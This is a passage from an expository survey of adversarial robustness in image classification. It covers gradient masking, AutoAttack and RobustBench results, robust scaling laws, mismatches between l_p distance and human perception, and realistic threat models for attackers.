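Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured the loss in accuracy for 186 published robust models. Where there was a figure for a normally trained model of the same architecture, the robust models were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at the usual l_∞ budget and 14.0 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the average loss was 8.5 points at the usual budget of 4/255. These comparisons are rough because the figures come from different papers with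 different training recipes. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models were also trained on extra data, which probably makes the loss look smaller than it is.

The loss isn't universal. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the ordinary error rate from 0.94% to 0.84%.

### When a failed attack means little

An attack can miss adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The measured value can be far too high if a defence makes the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples without removing them. Researchers call this gradient masking.

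Defensive distillation, an early case, trains a network in a way that produces very large scores just before the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. If the score for the correct label is 200 higher than any other, the gradient of the loss is on the order of e^−200, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM leaves every pixel unchanged and the image counts as robust.

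In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scaled down the scores before the softmax and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack produced their chosen wrong label on 96.4% of the images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

Training with FGSM can mask gradients too. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, reports that models trained this way resisted white-box attacks better than black-box ones. This is a warning sign, because a white-box attacker has more information and should never do worse. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner therefore asked defenders to run a strong attack on the defended model and to show that strong adversarial examples made on an undefended model fail to transfer to the defended one.

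Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly. Some of the defences inserted a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding the pixel values to a few levels. The attackers kept this step when running the network forward but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Other defences changed the picture or the network at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw was a poor guide to the next. The attackers overcame this by averaging the gradient over many draws. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that held up.

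Defenders responded by testing their models with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they took from recent conferences, although nearly all had been tested this way. So even when defenders made an honest effort to break their own model and failed, that was weak evidence of robustness.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

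Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 as a common minimum test of robustness. It combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes and use different losses, and a third searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error. It uses only the model's outputs, so masked gradients do not stop it. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

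RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack at fixed budgets. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced it, invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags a result as possibly too high. The leaderboard therefore has two robustness columns, one for accuracy under AutoAttack and one for the lowest accuracy any known attack has produced.

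Some published defences had been badly measured. In April 2026, the bottom of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table included four from 2019 and 2020 with clean accuracy between 89% and 94% but robust accuracy between 0% and 1.4%. An undefended network scored 0%. The 2017 model of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, less than two points below the figure they first reported, despite years of better attacks.

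AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest signals in each layer, which makes the output jump as the input changes. Its accuracy was 18.5% under AutoAttack and 7.4% after more restarts of two of AutoAttack's component attacks.

A more recent case, *MeanSparse* (2024), almost took first place on the leaderboard. It takes a trained robust network and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. The best CIFAR-10 model scored 73.71% without the operation. With it, the model scored 78.21% under 50-step PGD and 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack that used a smooth stand-in for the operation reduced the score to 73.10%, erasing the apparent gain. The same thing happened with another model on the leaderboard, which scored 71.07% without the operation, 72.08% with it under AutoAttack, and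 68.94% with it under the adaptive attack.

### The best scores in 2026

The model without that extra operation, by Bartoldson and colleagues, was still first on CIFAR-10 in April 2026, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it as first. On the RobustBench table, the best entries from 2019, 2020 and 2023 have robust accuracies of 59.53%, 65.87% and 71.07%. Much of the improvement came with extra training images, which by 2023 meant 50 million synthetic ones from image generators.

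Scores are lower when there are more classes. The best CIFAR-100 score on RobustBench in April 2026 was 42.66% at 8/255. On ImageNet, Bunzel gives the leaderboard's best as 62.12% at 4/255, with 78.80% clean accuracy. That figure may well be too high, because the model uses the *MeanSparse* operation and the figure comes from AutoAttack alone. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack for a larger model that is not on the leaderboard, with one billion parameters and trained on one billion images.

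According to Bunzel, the newest model on RobustBench in July 2026 dated from 2024. A leaderboard lists only what people submit, so the gap could mean that researchers have moved on to other problems. It could also mean that further gains now require very large amounts of compute, as Bartoldson and colleagues had predicted.

### Scaling laws and human performance

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computing power alone would solve CIFAR-10. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures from generators of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the loss. For perfectly realistic synthetic pictures, it reduces to

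L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and A, B, α, β and E are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E remains however large they become, and lower-quality pictures make it larger.

The formula gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computing between network size, N, and the number of training pictures, D. In the fit, the best N grows as the computing budget to the power 0.48 and the best D as the budget to the power 0.52. With a hundred times as much computing, the network should therefore be about 9 times larger and train on about 11 times as many pictures. By this measure, the previous leading approach used too large a network and too little data. With the same amount of computing, a network of 79 million parameters reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network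 of 267 million. More computing then produced the 73.71% record.

The same fit predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Even with unlimited realistic pictures, reaching human performance would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The best model in the study used a little over 10^21, so the prediction extends about a billionfold beyond the data, and the exact plateau deserves little confidence. The prediction of slow growth well before the plateau is better supported, because new models with training settings chosen using the formula beat the earlier ones.

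If a perfect classifier could score 100%, a plateau at 90% would be a failure of the training method. To find out whether one could, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best model, each within 8/255 of an original test picture. They got about 64% right on average. Assuming that people would also get right the 7,371 pictures that had not fooled the model, average human accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.46%, almost the same as the predicted plateau. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would have scored 85.31%.

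Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labeled object. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four raters (including GPT-4) named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the model and most of the people made the same mistake, because the attack had made the picture look like a different object.

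Three raters from the research team are a small and hardly neutral sample, and the close match with the predicted plateau may be partly luck. The pictures were also hard, since the raters misclassified some of the unaltered versions. But every rater did at least 21% worse on the attacked pictures than on the originals, so the perturbations did affect what people saw. Because the attack targeted the network, 90.46% does not measure how well people would resist an attack aimed at them.

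So at 8/255, the assumption that every picture in the ball keeps its meaning is false for some standard test pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues found early signs that training attacks also create such invalid pictures, in which case the network learns from wrong labels. They proposed removing from the test any picture that AutoAttack can make invalid. On the remaining 9,273 pictures, their model scores 79.49%, and people are estimated to score 96.46%. RobustBench had not adopted the change by April 2026 and still listed the model at 73.71%.

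## Where distance and human judgement disagree

Two images can look the same to a person but be far apart in every l_p norm, or show different things but be close together. In either case, robust accuracy within an l_p ball is a poor estimate of how a classifier would do against an attacker who is free to make other changes.

### Moving a picture by one pixel

Take a grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels with vertical stripes, each eight pixels wide, alternately black (0) and white (1). Move the whole picture one pixel to the right, and put the column that falls off the right edge back on the left. Black meets white in four places, counting the join between the two edges, and at each of them a column of 32 pixels switches colour. The other 896 pixels keep their values. So 4 × 32 = 128 pixels change by the full 1, and the size of the change is:

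- 128 under l_0 and under l_1
- √128 ≈ 11.3 under l_2
- 1 under l_∞

A 32-by-32 greyscale picture shows black and white vertical stripes, each eight pixels wide, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Moving the stripes sideways by one pixel produces an l_2 distance of 11.3, more than 22 times the usual budget for CIFAR-10, and an l_∞ distance of 1, the largest possible. Nobody would say that the picture now shows something else. Moving the stripes by eight pixels turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The l_2 distance is then 32, the largest possible for two greyscale pictures of this size, but the picture still shows stripes eight pixels wide.

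Inverting a rectangle of 8 by 16 pixels in the unshifted stripes also changes 128 pixels by 1, so it is the same size as the one-pixel shift under every l_p norm, although it spoils an eighth of the picture. An l_p norm depends only on how much each value changes, not on where the changes are or whether they fit together.

As with the stripes, moving a photograph slightly can produce a large distance. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, compared two 32-by-32 colour photographs, of a dog and a horse, with slightly rotated and shifted copies. A network classified the copy of the dog as a cat and the copy of the horse as a truck. In each copy, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed. The l_2 distance from the original was at least 15.8, out of a possible 55.4, and the l_∞ distance was at least 0.87.

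### Rotations and shifts as an attack

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let an attacker rotate a picture by up to 30° either way and shift it horizontally and vertically. Each shift could be up to about a tenth of the picture's width, or 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Because the attacker chooses only three numbers, it can try a grid of 31 angles and 5 × 5 shifts, 775 combinations in all. A picture counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every combination.

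| Data and training | Unaltered | One random change | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, l_∞ adversarial | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, l_∞ adversarial | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, worst of ten | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

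Engstrom and colleagues found that adversarial training in the l_∞ ball barely helped against rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST it made the network far worse at handling them. When they combined small pixel perturbations with the rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy roughly added up.

A 30° rotation is easy to see, but the attack relies on the fact that a tilted dog is still a dog. Rotation also cuts off the corners of the picture, which might have explained some of the errors. Engstrom and colleagues checked this by adding a black border wide enough that nothing was lost. The accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network trained on the bordered pictures still fell to 6.6% under the attack.

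Gradient search worked poorly here. Following the gradient for 200 steps left the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 62.7% accuracy, while trying ten random combinations of angle and shift and keeping the worst left it with 20.1%. The loss has many low peaks as a function of angle and shift, and a gradient search gets stuck on them. Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD reaches almost the same loss from any starting point in the l_∞ ball, but that doesn't hold for angles and shifts. A defender who tested only with gradients would have thought the network much more robust than it was.

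The "worst of ten" rows give results for a defence designed for this attack. For each training picture, the defender tries ten random rotations and shifts and trains on the one with the highest loss, which takes about six times as long as ordinary training. Engstrom and colleagues combined this training with a vote over the network's predictions for several randomly transformed copies of each test picture, and reached 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Networks can therefore be trained to withstand rotations with little or no loss of clean accuracy, but the defender has to anticipate rotations.

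### New colours and stuck-on patches

In the l_p model, the attacker adds a separate amount to each pixel value. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, made the attacker use a single function f for the whole picture:

(x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

Here each xᵢ is the colour of a pixel. If f makes one red pixel lighter, it makes every pixel of the same red lighter too, so outlines and shading remain. Because uniform changes are harder to notice, Laidlaw and Feizi's attack, ReColorAdv, lets each colour value change by up to 0.1, about 25/255, or three times the usual budget. It also requires f to change similar colours in similar ways, and finds the best f with PGD. A stronger version uses a colour space in which equal distances look about equally different to people.

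An attacker who may both recolour and perturb a picture can produce results that neither method allows alone. Suppose two pixels both have the value 0.8. The attacker darkens the picture by 10%, which takes both pixels to 0.72, and then adds 0.03 to the first, which takes it to 0.75. The second pixel has moved by 0.08, so a perturbation within an l_∞ budget of 0.03 could not produce this picture. Recolouring alone could not produce it either, because it applies the same function of colour to every pixel and would leave the two pixels equal.

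Laidlaw and Feizi trained CIFAR-10 networks against different attacks and tested each network on all of them. "Warping" is an existing attack that moves pixels by small amounts that vary smoothly across the image. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training, also designed for perturbations in a norm ball.

| Trained against | No attack | Recolouring | l_∞, 8/255 | Warping | All three at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
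| Nothing | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Recolouring | 88.7% | 45.8% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| l_∞ | 84.8% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 16.0% | 2.2% |
| Warping | 82.7% | 8.0% | 0.5% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| All three | 88.9% | 17.2% | 7.3% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| l_∞, with TRADES | 84.4% | 59.2% | 53.6% | 26.6% | 5.7% |

Surprisingly, training in the norm ball protected against recolouring better than training on recoloured pictures did, and one form of it, TRADES, matched the specialised training against warping. Laidlaw and Feizi explain the first result by the fact that norm-bounded and recolouring attacks both change pixels one at a time, while warping moves them. The networks were small and the plain l_∞ training was weak by the standards of the field, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. The worrying result is in the last column, where no network kept even 6% accuracy against all three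 methods together, including the network trained on that combination.

Removing colour does not protect a network against recolouring either. A network that first converted each picture to grey had 4.1% accuracy under the attack, which also changes brightness. The conversion also lowered accuracy on unmodified pictures by about four points.

Patches are a different kind of large change, confined to a small area. A 40-by-40-pixel patch on the 200-by-200 stop sign photograph alters 4% of the pixels. If each of the 4,800 values moves by 0.5, the l_2 distance is about 35, but a driver would see a sign with a sticker on it. Tom Brown and colleagues published an adversarial patch in 2017 that an attacker can place in any scene. Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put patches on stop signs, and Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition with modified eyeglass frames. Tiny perturbations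 are poorly suited to attacks on real objects because, as Laidlaw and Feizi point out, noise in the environment could drown them out.

These attacks are awkward to use for comparing defences. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) left them out of the broad test in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* because someone has to make the object and each attack applies only to certain kinds of image.

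### Pictures inside the ball that show something else

The opposite failure occurs when a small change alters what the picture shows. Some ordinary MNIST digits of different classes are close to each other. Goodfellow looked for the closest such pairs, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. He found a 3 and a 7 that differ in only 63 pixels, and a 7 and a 9 with an l_2 distance of 3.2. Under l_0, l_1 and l_2, pairs like these were closer than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. The l_∞ distance within these pairs was almost 1, which made l_∞ look like the safer choice.

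Sharif and colleagues tested whether pictures separated by a small distance look alike to people. They recruited 399 participants online and ran one study for each of l_0, l_2 and l_∞. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 small pictures. One group saw ordinary pictures, a second saw adversarial examples made to fool only a network, and a third saw pictures equally close to the originals but designed to mislead people as well. If the third group's labels differed from the first's, the altered pictures could not be perceptually similar to the originals, however small the distance. When about 4% of a digit's pixels were changed (roughly 31 of 784), the third group gave the original label only 3% of the time. Published l_0 attacks had used changes of comparable size.

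Sharif and colleagues noted that published adversarial examples may still be imperceptible. A typical attack follows the network's gradient and does not search for changes that mislead people. But a limit on distance does not rule out such changes, so a defence that claims robustness over the whole ball is claiming it for them too.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the two kinds of error separate definitions. Write O(x) for the label that people give to x. Starting from a picture x that the classifier f gets right, a changed picture x* within distance ε is

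- a sensitivity adversarial example if f(x*) ≠ f(x)
- an invariance adversarial example if f(x*) = f(x) but O(x*) ≠ O(x), and people still see some valid class in x*

Nearly all attack research studies the first kind of adversarial example, in which the classifier's output changes but the human label O does not. It assumes that O(x*) = O(x) throughout the norm ball. In the second kind, the human label changes but the classifier's output stays the same. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5.

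Tramèr and colleagues made such pictures automatically by taking a test digit and searching the training set for the closest digit of another class, trying small rotations and shifts of each candidate to line it up. They then used the difference between the two digits to build a perturbation within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

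The automatic l_0 attack succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, changing an average of 26 pixels. The automatic l_∞ attack succeeded on 21 at a budget of 0.3 and on 37 at 0.4. Attacks made by hand succeeded 88% of the time at 0.4, so the automatic method badly underestimated how many digits have a nearby image that belongs to a different class.

The robust networks did worse than an undefended one. On the successful examples at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that budget never agreed with them. This comparison rests on few digits, since only about a fifth of the automatic attempts had succeeded at 0.3. But when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people fell as the training budget rose, and even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable than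 an undefended one.

They also tested a certified network, whose makers had proved that no l_∞ change of up to 0.4 could move its prediction away from the original label on 87% of the test digits. On the 100 automatically generated examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only about 60%. On the handmade digits, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the prediction stays the same even when the correct label has changed, as it had for many of these digits.

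A network can ignore such changes and still classify 99% of ordinary digits correctly because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, and the in-between digits that would expose the problem hardly ever occur. Features that people would not rely on can therefore work very well. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of pixels brighter than one half, which in MNIST helps to predict an 8 and withstands noise of size 0.4. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made the networks agree with people more often, although those trained to withstand large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one.

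An l_∞ budget of 0.4 is 102/255, far above anything researchers use for photographs, so MNIST is an extreme case. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only vision task on which networks could withstand large perturbations at all. For photographs, they cite an earlier study by Sharif and colleagues, in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. They also cite an earlier finding that a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class. Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid pictures even at 8/255, the standard CIFAR-10 budget, though only for a minority of the test pictures.

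### Two sets that overlap

Let B be the ball around a photograph of a stop sign, and let V be the set of pictures that an attacker could present and that still show a stop sign. Rotated, recoloured and stickered signs belong to V but mostly lie outside B. Pictures in B that no longer show a stop sign are outside V. So the ball misses much of what the attacker can do, but it would be wrong to call it a subset of the attacker's options, because it also contains pictures on which a changed answer is correct. (Attackers who need no starting picture at all have still more freedom.)

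Robust accuracy overestimates security when V contains successful attacks outside B, and underestimates it when the classifier changes its answer on a picture whose class has changed, because the test counts that change as a mistake.

Adjusting the radius can't remove both kinds of disagreement. Let ε* be the distance from a picture x to the nearest picture of another class, and suppose that some other picture of x's class is farther away than ε*. If the radius is ε* or less, the ball around x excludes that second picture, so a classifier that is perfectly robust within the ball may still misclassify it. If the radius is larger, robustness requires the classifier to misclassify the nearest picture of the other class. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the problem with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Pasting a pineapple over the bird is a change of l_2 size 19, and random noise of the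 same size is practically invisible. A classifier should react to the pineapple and ignore the noise.

### What training in the ball does for other attacks

Defenders of norm-bounded training can argue that it also makes networks robust to changes outside the norm ball, which would make the mismatch between distance and human judgement matter much less. The results on colour support this argument, but those on rotation count against it, so whether it holds depends on the attack.

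Kang and colleagues tried to settle the question with a wider range of attacks. They trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, against eight attacks at different strengths. They used six of the attacks to test robustness to unforeseen attacks: l_1 perturbations, elastic warping, and four new ones. The new attacks optimise simulated fog, simulated snow, a textured noise called Gabor noise, and errors in the frequencies that JPEG compression stores. The snow attack can choose the brightness of each snowflake, so it shows how badly a network can fail, though nobody would expect the worst possible snowfall in practice.

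Some attacks are harder to withstand than others, so a plain average would be hard to interpret. For each attack A, Kang and colleagues therefore divided the network's accuracy by the best accuracy that training directly against A could achieve, with both summed over six strengths:

score(A) = 100 × Σₖ accuracy(A, εₖ) / Σₖ best accuracy(A, εₖ).

A score of 100 means that the network does as well as networks trained for that attack. The last column below is the average over the six attacks.

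| l_∞ training budget | Clean accuracy | Score against l_∞ | Score against the six others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training with a small l_∞ budget of 4/255 tripled the score against attacks that the network had never seen. As the budget grew beyond 8/255, the network kept improving against l_∞ attacks but got worse against the others. A defender who measured only l_∞ robustness would have missed this decline. Training in an l_2 ball worked better, with a best score of 50.7. It helped against every attack except fog, including snow and warping, which have little in common with an l_2 perturbation. Its best score was still far below the 80 to over 90 that networks reached against the attacks they had trained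 on.

The revised version of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2023), keeps the title but includes nineteen attacks, none of them confined to an l_p ball in pixel space. It reports plain accuracy on the full ImageNet, averaged over eight of the attacks. A study with human participants checked that the pictures kept their meaning at the strength used. A normally trained ResNet-50, a widely used network of moderate size, scored 1.6%. Adversarial training raised this only to 10.0% with an l_∞ budget of 8/255 and to 13.9% with an l_2 budget of 5, while clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to about 55%.

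The pattern is less clear in larger and newer networks. ConvNeXt-V2-large, trained without any attacks, scored 0.0% against l_∞ perturbations of 4/255 and averaged 19.2% across the eight unforeseen attacks. A smaller ConvNeXt network with l_∞ adversarial training scored 58.0% and 22.3%, so the two differed greatly on l_∞ perturbations but only slightly in their average on unforeseen attacks. The adversarially trained network was much better against the JPEG attack (39.0% vs. 0.0%) and much worse against one that overlays coloured polygons (2.5% vs. 16.1%). DINOv2, a large pretrained model without adversarial training, had the highest average of all on the unforeseen attacks, 27.7%.

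Even if robustness in the norm ball is necessary for robustness in general, as Rando and colleagues argue, training in the ball may not be the best way to prepare for other attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues found that general progress in computer vision had at least partly improved robustness to unforeseen attacks. Kang and colleagues had already found that AugMix, which takes less compute and trains on random mixtures of simple image alterations, raised an ordinary ResNet-50's robustness score from 13.2 to 23.2 and its clean accuracy by about a point. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

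### Larger balls and several norms

The striped picture shows why a larger ball is a poor remedy. An l_∞ ball that includes the one-pixel shift must have a radius of 1, so it includes every possible picture. An l_2 ball that includes the shift must have a radius of 11.3, so it also includes every way of inverting 128 pixels. In experiments, Kang and colleagues found that large budgets reduced robustness to unforeseen attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues found that they made networks insensitive to real changes of class.

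A defender can instead train against l_1, l_2 and l_∞ perturbations together, so that the attacker may choose any of the three. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) studied the trade-offs in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. Kang and colleagues used one of their training rules, which attacks each picture under two norms and trains on the version with the higher loss. Combining l_∞ and l_2 took twice as much computing as l_2 alone and raised the best score against unforeseen attacks from 50.7 to 50.9. Combining l_∞ and l_1 was worse than training against l_1 alone at the same strength.

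Measuring robustness to a union also requires a stronger search, because one weak attack can make a classifier seem more robust than it is. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which proposes a competing method, warns that the accuracies Tramèr and Boneh reported might fall if the attacks were restarted from several random points. Its own comparison on CIFAR-10 also used no repeated restarts, to match theirs.

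A union of norm balls protects against an attacker who switches norms, but it doesn't match human judgement any better. The CIFAR-10 comparison used an l_∞ budget of 4/255 and an l_1 budget of 7.84. The one-pixel shift of the stripes has an l_1 size of 128 and is far outside both balls. The union also contains every class-changing picture that is in any of the balls.

### Distances closer to perception

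A better distance would address both errors together. It would call the shifted stripes close and the pineapple far. The usual candidate is LPIPS, which feeds both pictures to a neural network and compares the signals inside it:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂,

where φ(x) lists the network's internal signals for the picture x, suitably scaled. Researchers have shown that this distance correlates with human judgements of similarity. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses it to define the allowed set, attacks within that set, and trains on the results. According to the paper, the set closely approximates all the changes that people can't perceive, and the training carries over to attacks that the defender did not foresee.

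Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance aligned with human judgement is at least as hard as solving the classification problem. A distance is aligned if every picture is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. A defender who had such a distance could classify every picture correctly by storing one labelled picture of each class and giving each new picture the label of the nearest stored one, and so would not need a robust network.

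An imperfect distance can still be much better than l_2. But LPIPS comes from a neural network, and adversarial examples fool neural networks, so a good correlation with human judgement on ordinary distortions does not guarantee agreement on images that an attacker has optimised. Sharif and colleagues also discussed several alternatives, including structural similarity (SSIM), an older measure of image quality that needs no trained network, but offered only a preliminary analysis.

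*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) aims to make training against whatever attack the defender has also protect against other attacks. It adds variation regularisation to adversarial training, which penalises the network when its internal signals vary between attacked versions of the same picture. This raised accuracy against a union of attacks but somewhat lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures.

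One more approach describes the changes themselves. Kaufmann and colleagues wrote each of their attacks as a function A(x, δ), in which δ might hold the brightness of every snowflake or the displacement of every pixel, and the allowed set is

{ A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε }.

The norm still applies, but to δ, the settings of a transformation A that someone has chosen because it leaves the content alone. If A is differentiable, PGD works on δ much as it does on pixels, though the rotation results suggest that it may search badly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues for basing robust training on this kind of "model-based" perturbation instead of the norm ball. The ball has remained the default, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still defines adversarial perturbations by an l_p limit on pixels. A defender who gives up that default has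 to specify A in advance, and the tables for rotation and colour show that a network trained on one transformation may have almost no protection against another.

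## What real attackers are free to do

Rotations, recolouring and patches give an attacker more options than a norm ball does, but the attacker in those experiments still starts from a given picture. Someone who wants to stream a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter has different limits. The video can look obviously altered, as long as viewers can follow the fight. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Justin Gilmer, Ryan Adams and colleagues worked out such limits from plausible attacks on real systems and compared them with the norm ball.

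### Five sets of rules

The five sets of rules differ in whether the attacker is given a starting input and in what conditions the attacker's final input must meet.

| Rules | Starting input | Requirement | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | Nobody can tell the result from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | The content survives | Pirated video stream |
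| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | It looks or sounds like a real input | Voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It carries a particular kind of content or a working payload | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None | Stolen phone |

Video pirates already crop the picture or re-film a television screen to get past automatic matching. Their viewers are on their side and put up with the changes. When someone posts compromising pictures of another person on social media, the pictures can likewise look heavily edited, as long as the victim stays recognisable.

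In the voice assistant case, an attacker hides a command in a voicemail or a television advertisement, and the device unlocks a security system or buys something. Gilmer and colleagues admit that this case needs the extra assumptions that someone is in the room listening and that the device does not confirm the command aloud. Otherwise the attacker has no reason to disguise the sound, and the case becomes unconstrained.

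A spammer can send any message that delivers the advertisement, and a malware author can write any program that does the intended damage. Some spammers create an image from scratch to carry their text, so there is no original to measure a distance from. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its face recognition system anything they can physically make.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product, service or system whose attackers would have to use indistinguishable perturbations, and found no convincing example. An attacker who cannot find an invisible change can use a visible one or start from a different input, though subtlety often helps by delaying discovery and making the attack easier to deny. The search was informal and dates from 2018, so they may have missed a real case.

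The rules should also state who moves first. If an attacker settles on a method that doesn't depend on the defender's model, the defender can collect examples of the attacks and train on them. Norm-ball research usually assumes that the defender moves first and must then withstand every possible attack. In spam filtering, the two sides take turns. Sculley, Wachman and Brodley noticed that spammers were misspelling telltale words, so they designed a filter to handle the misspellings. Gilmer and colleagues praise this filter. A determined spammer could still beat it, but it stopped an attack that was common at the time.

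### Knocking over the stop sign

Papers on defences often cite an attacker who alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. A subtle alteration takes expertise, has to work in different light and from different angles, and may fail against the model in the actual car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Either method requires no knowledge of machine learning and will certainly keep the classifier from detecting the sign. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the makers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs anyway.

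A fallen sign is easy to notice and put back, so a subtle attack might last longer, but it is less clear who would want to carry one out. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) use the road sign example in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* but note that attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

Gilmer and colleagues applied the same test to other popular examples:

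- Patterned glasses can fool a face recognition system at a checkpoint, but a good prosthetic disguise could fool the guard too.
- A driver who alters a licence plate to mislead a traffic camera may only cause a person to review the photograph. A clear spray that overexposes the plate would also defeat a human reviewer.
- A cheque altered so that a machine reads a larger amount no longer matches its own image. A bank teller would spot this sooner than an ordinary forgery.

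They describe these examples as sketches, and they had no inside knowledge of the systems involved. The examples show that an easier attack is often available, but not how often attackers choose it.

### Attacks that change nothing

An attacker who can choose the input may not need to alter it. The attacker can submit ordinary inputs and wait for a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Adversarial training often makes this attack easier because it lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 4.8% of unaltered pictures after normal training and 12.7% after adversarial training. An attacker who submits random pictures would need about 21 tries on average to find an error in the normally trained network and about 8 in the adversarially trained one.

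Some people fool image classifiers for fun. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that checks whether a photograph shows a hot dog, posted pictures that fooled it, including pictures of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. These users presumably knew nothing about the app's model.

Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with the others about how much these errors matter for security. In his view, what counts is whether an attacker can find errors easily and repeat them, and whether other models share them. FGSM finds an error near almost any picture for most undefended networks, although the points it produces make up a vanishingly small part of the space of pictures. He therefore wanted defenders to estimate how often an attacker would be present. If a share p of the inputs comes from attackers, the expected accuracy is

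(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy.

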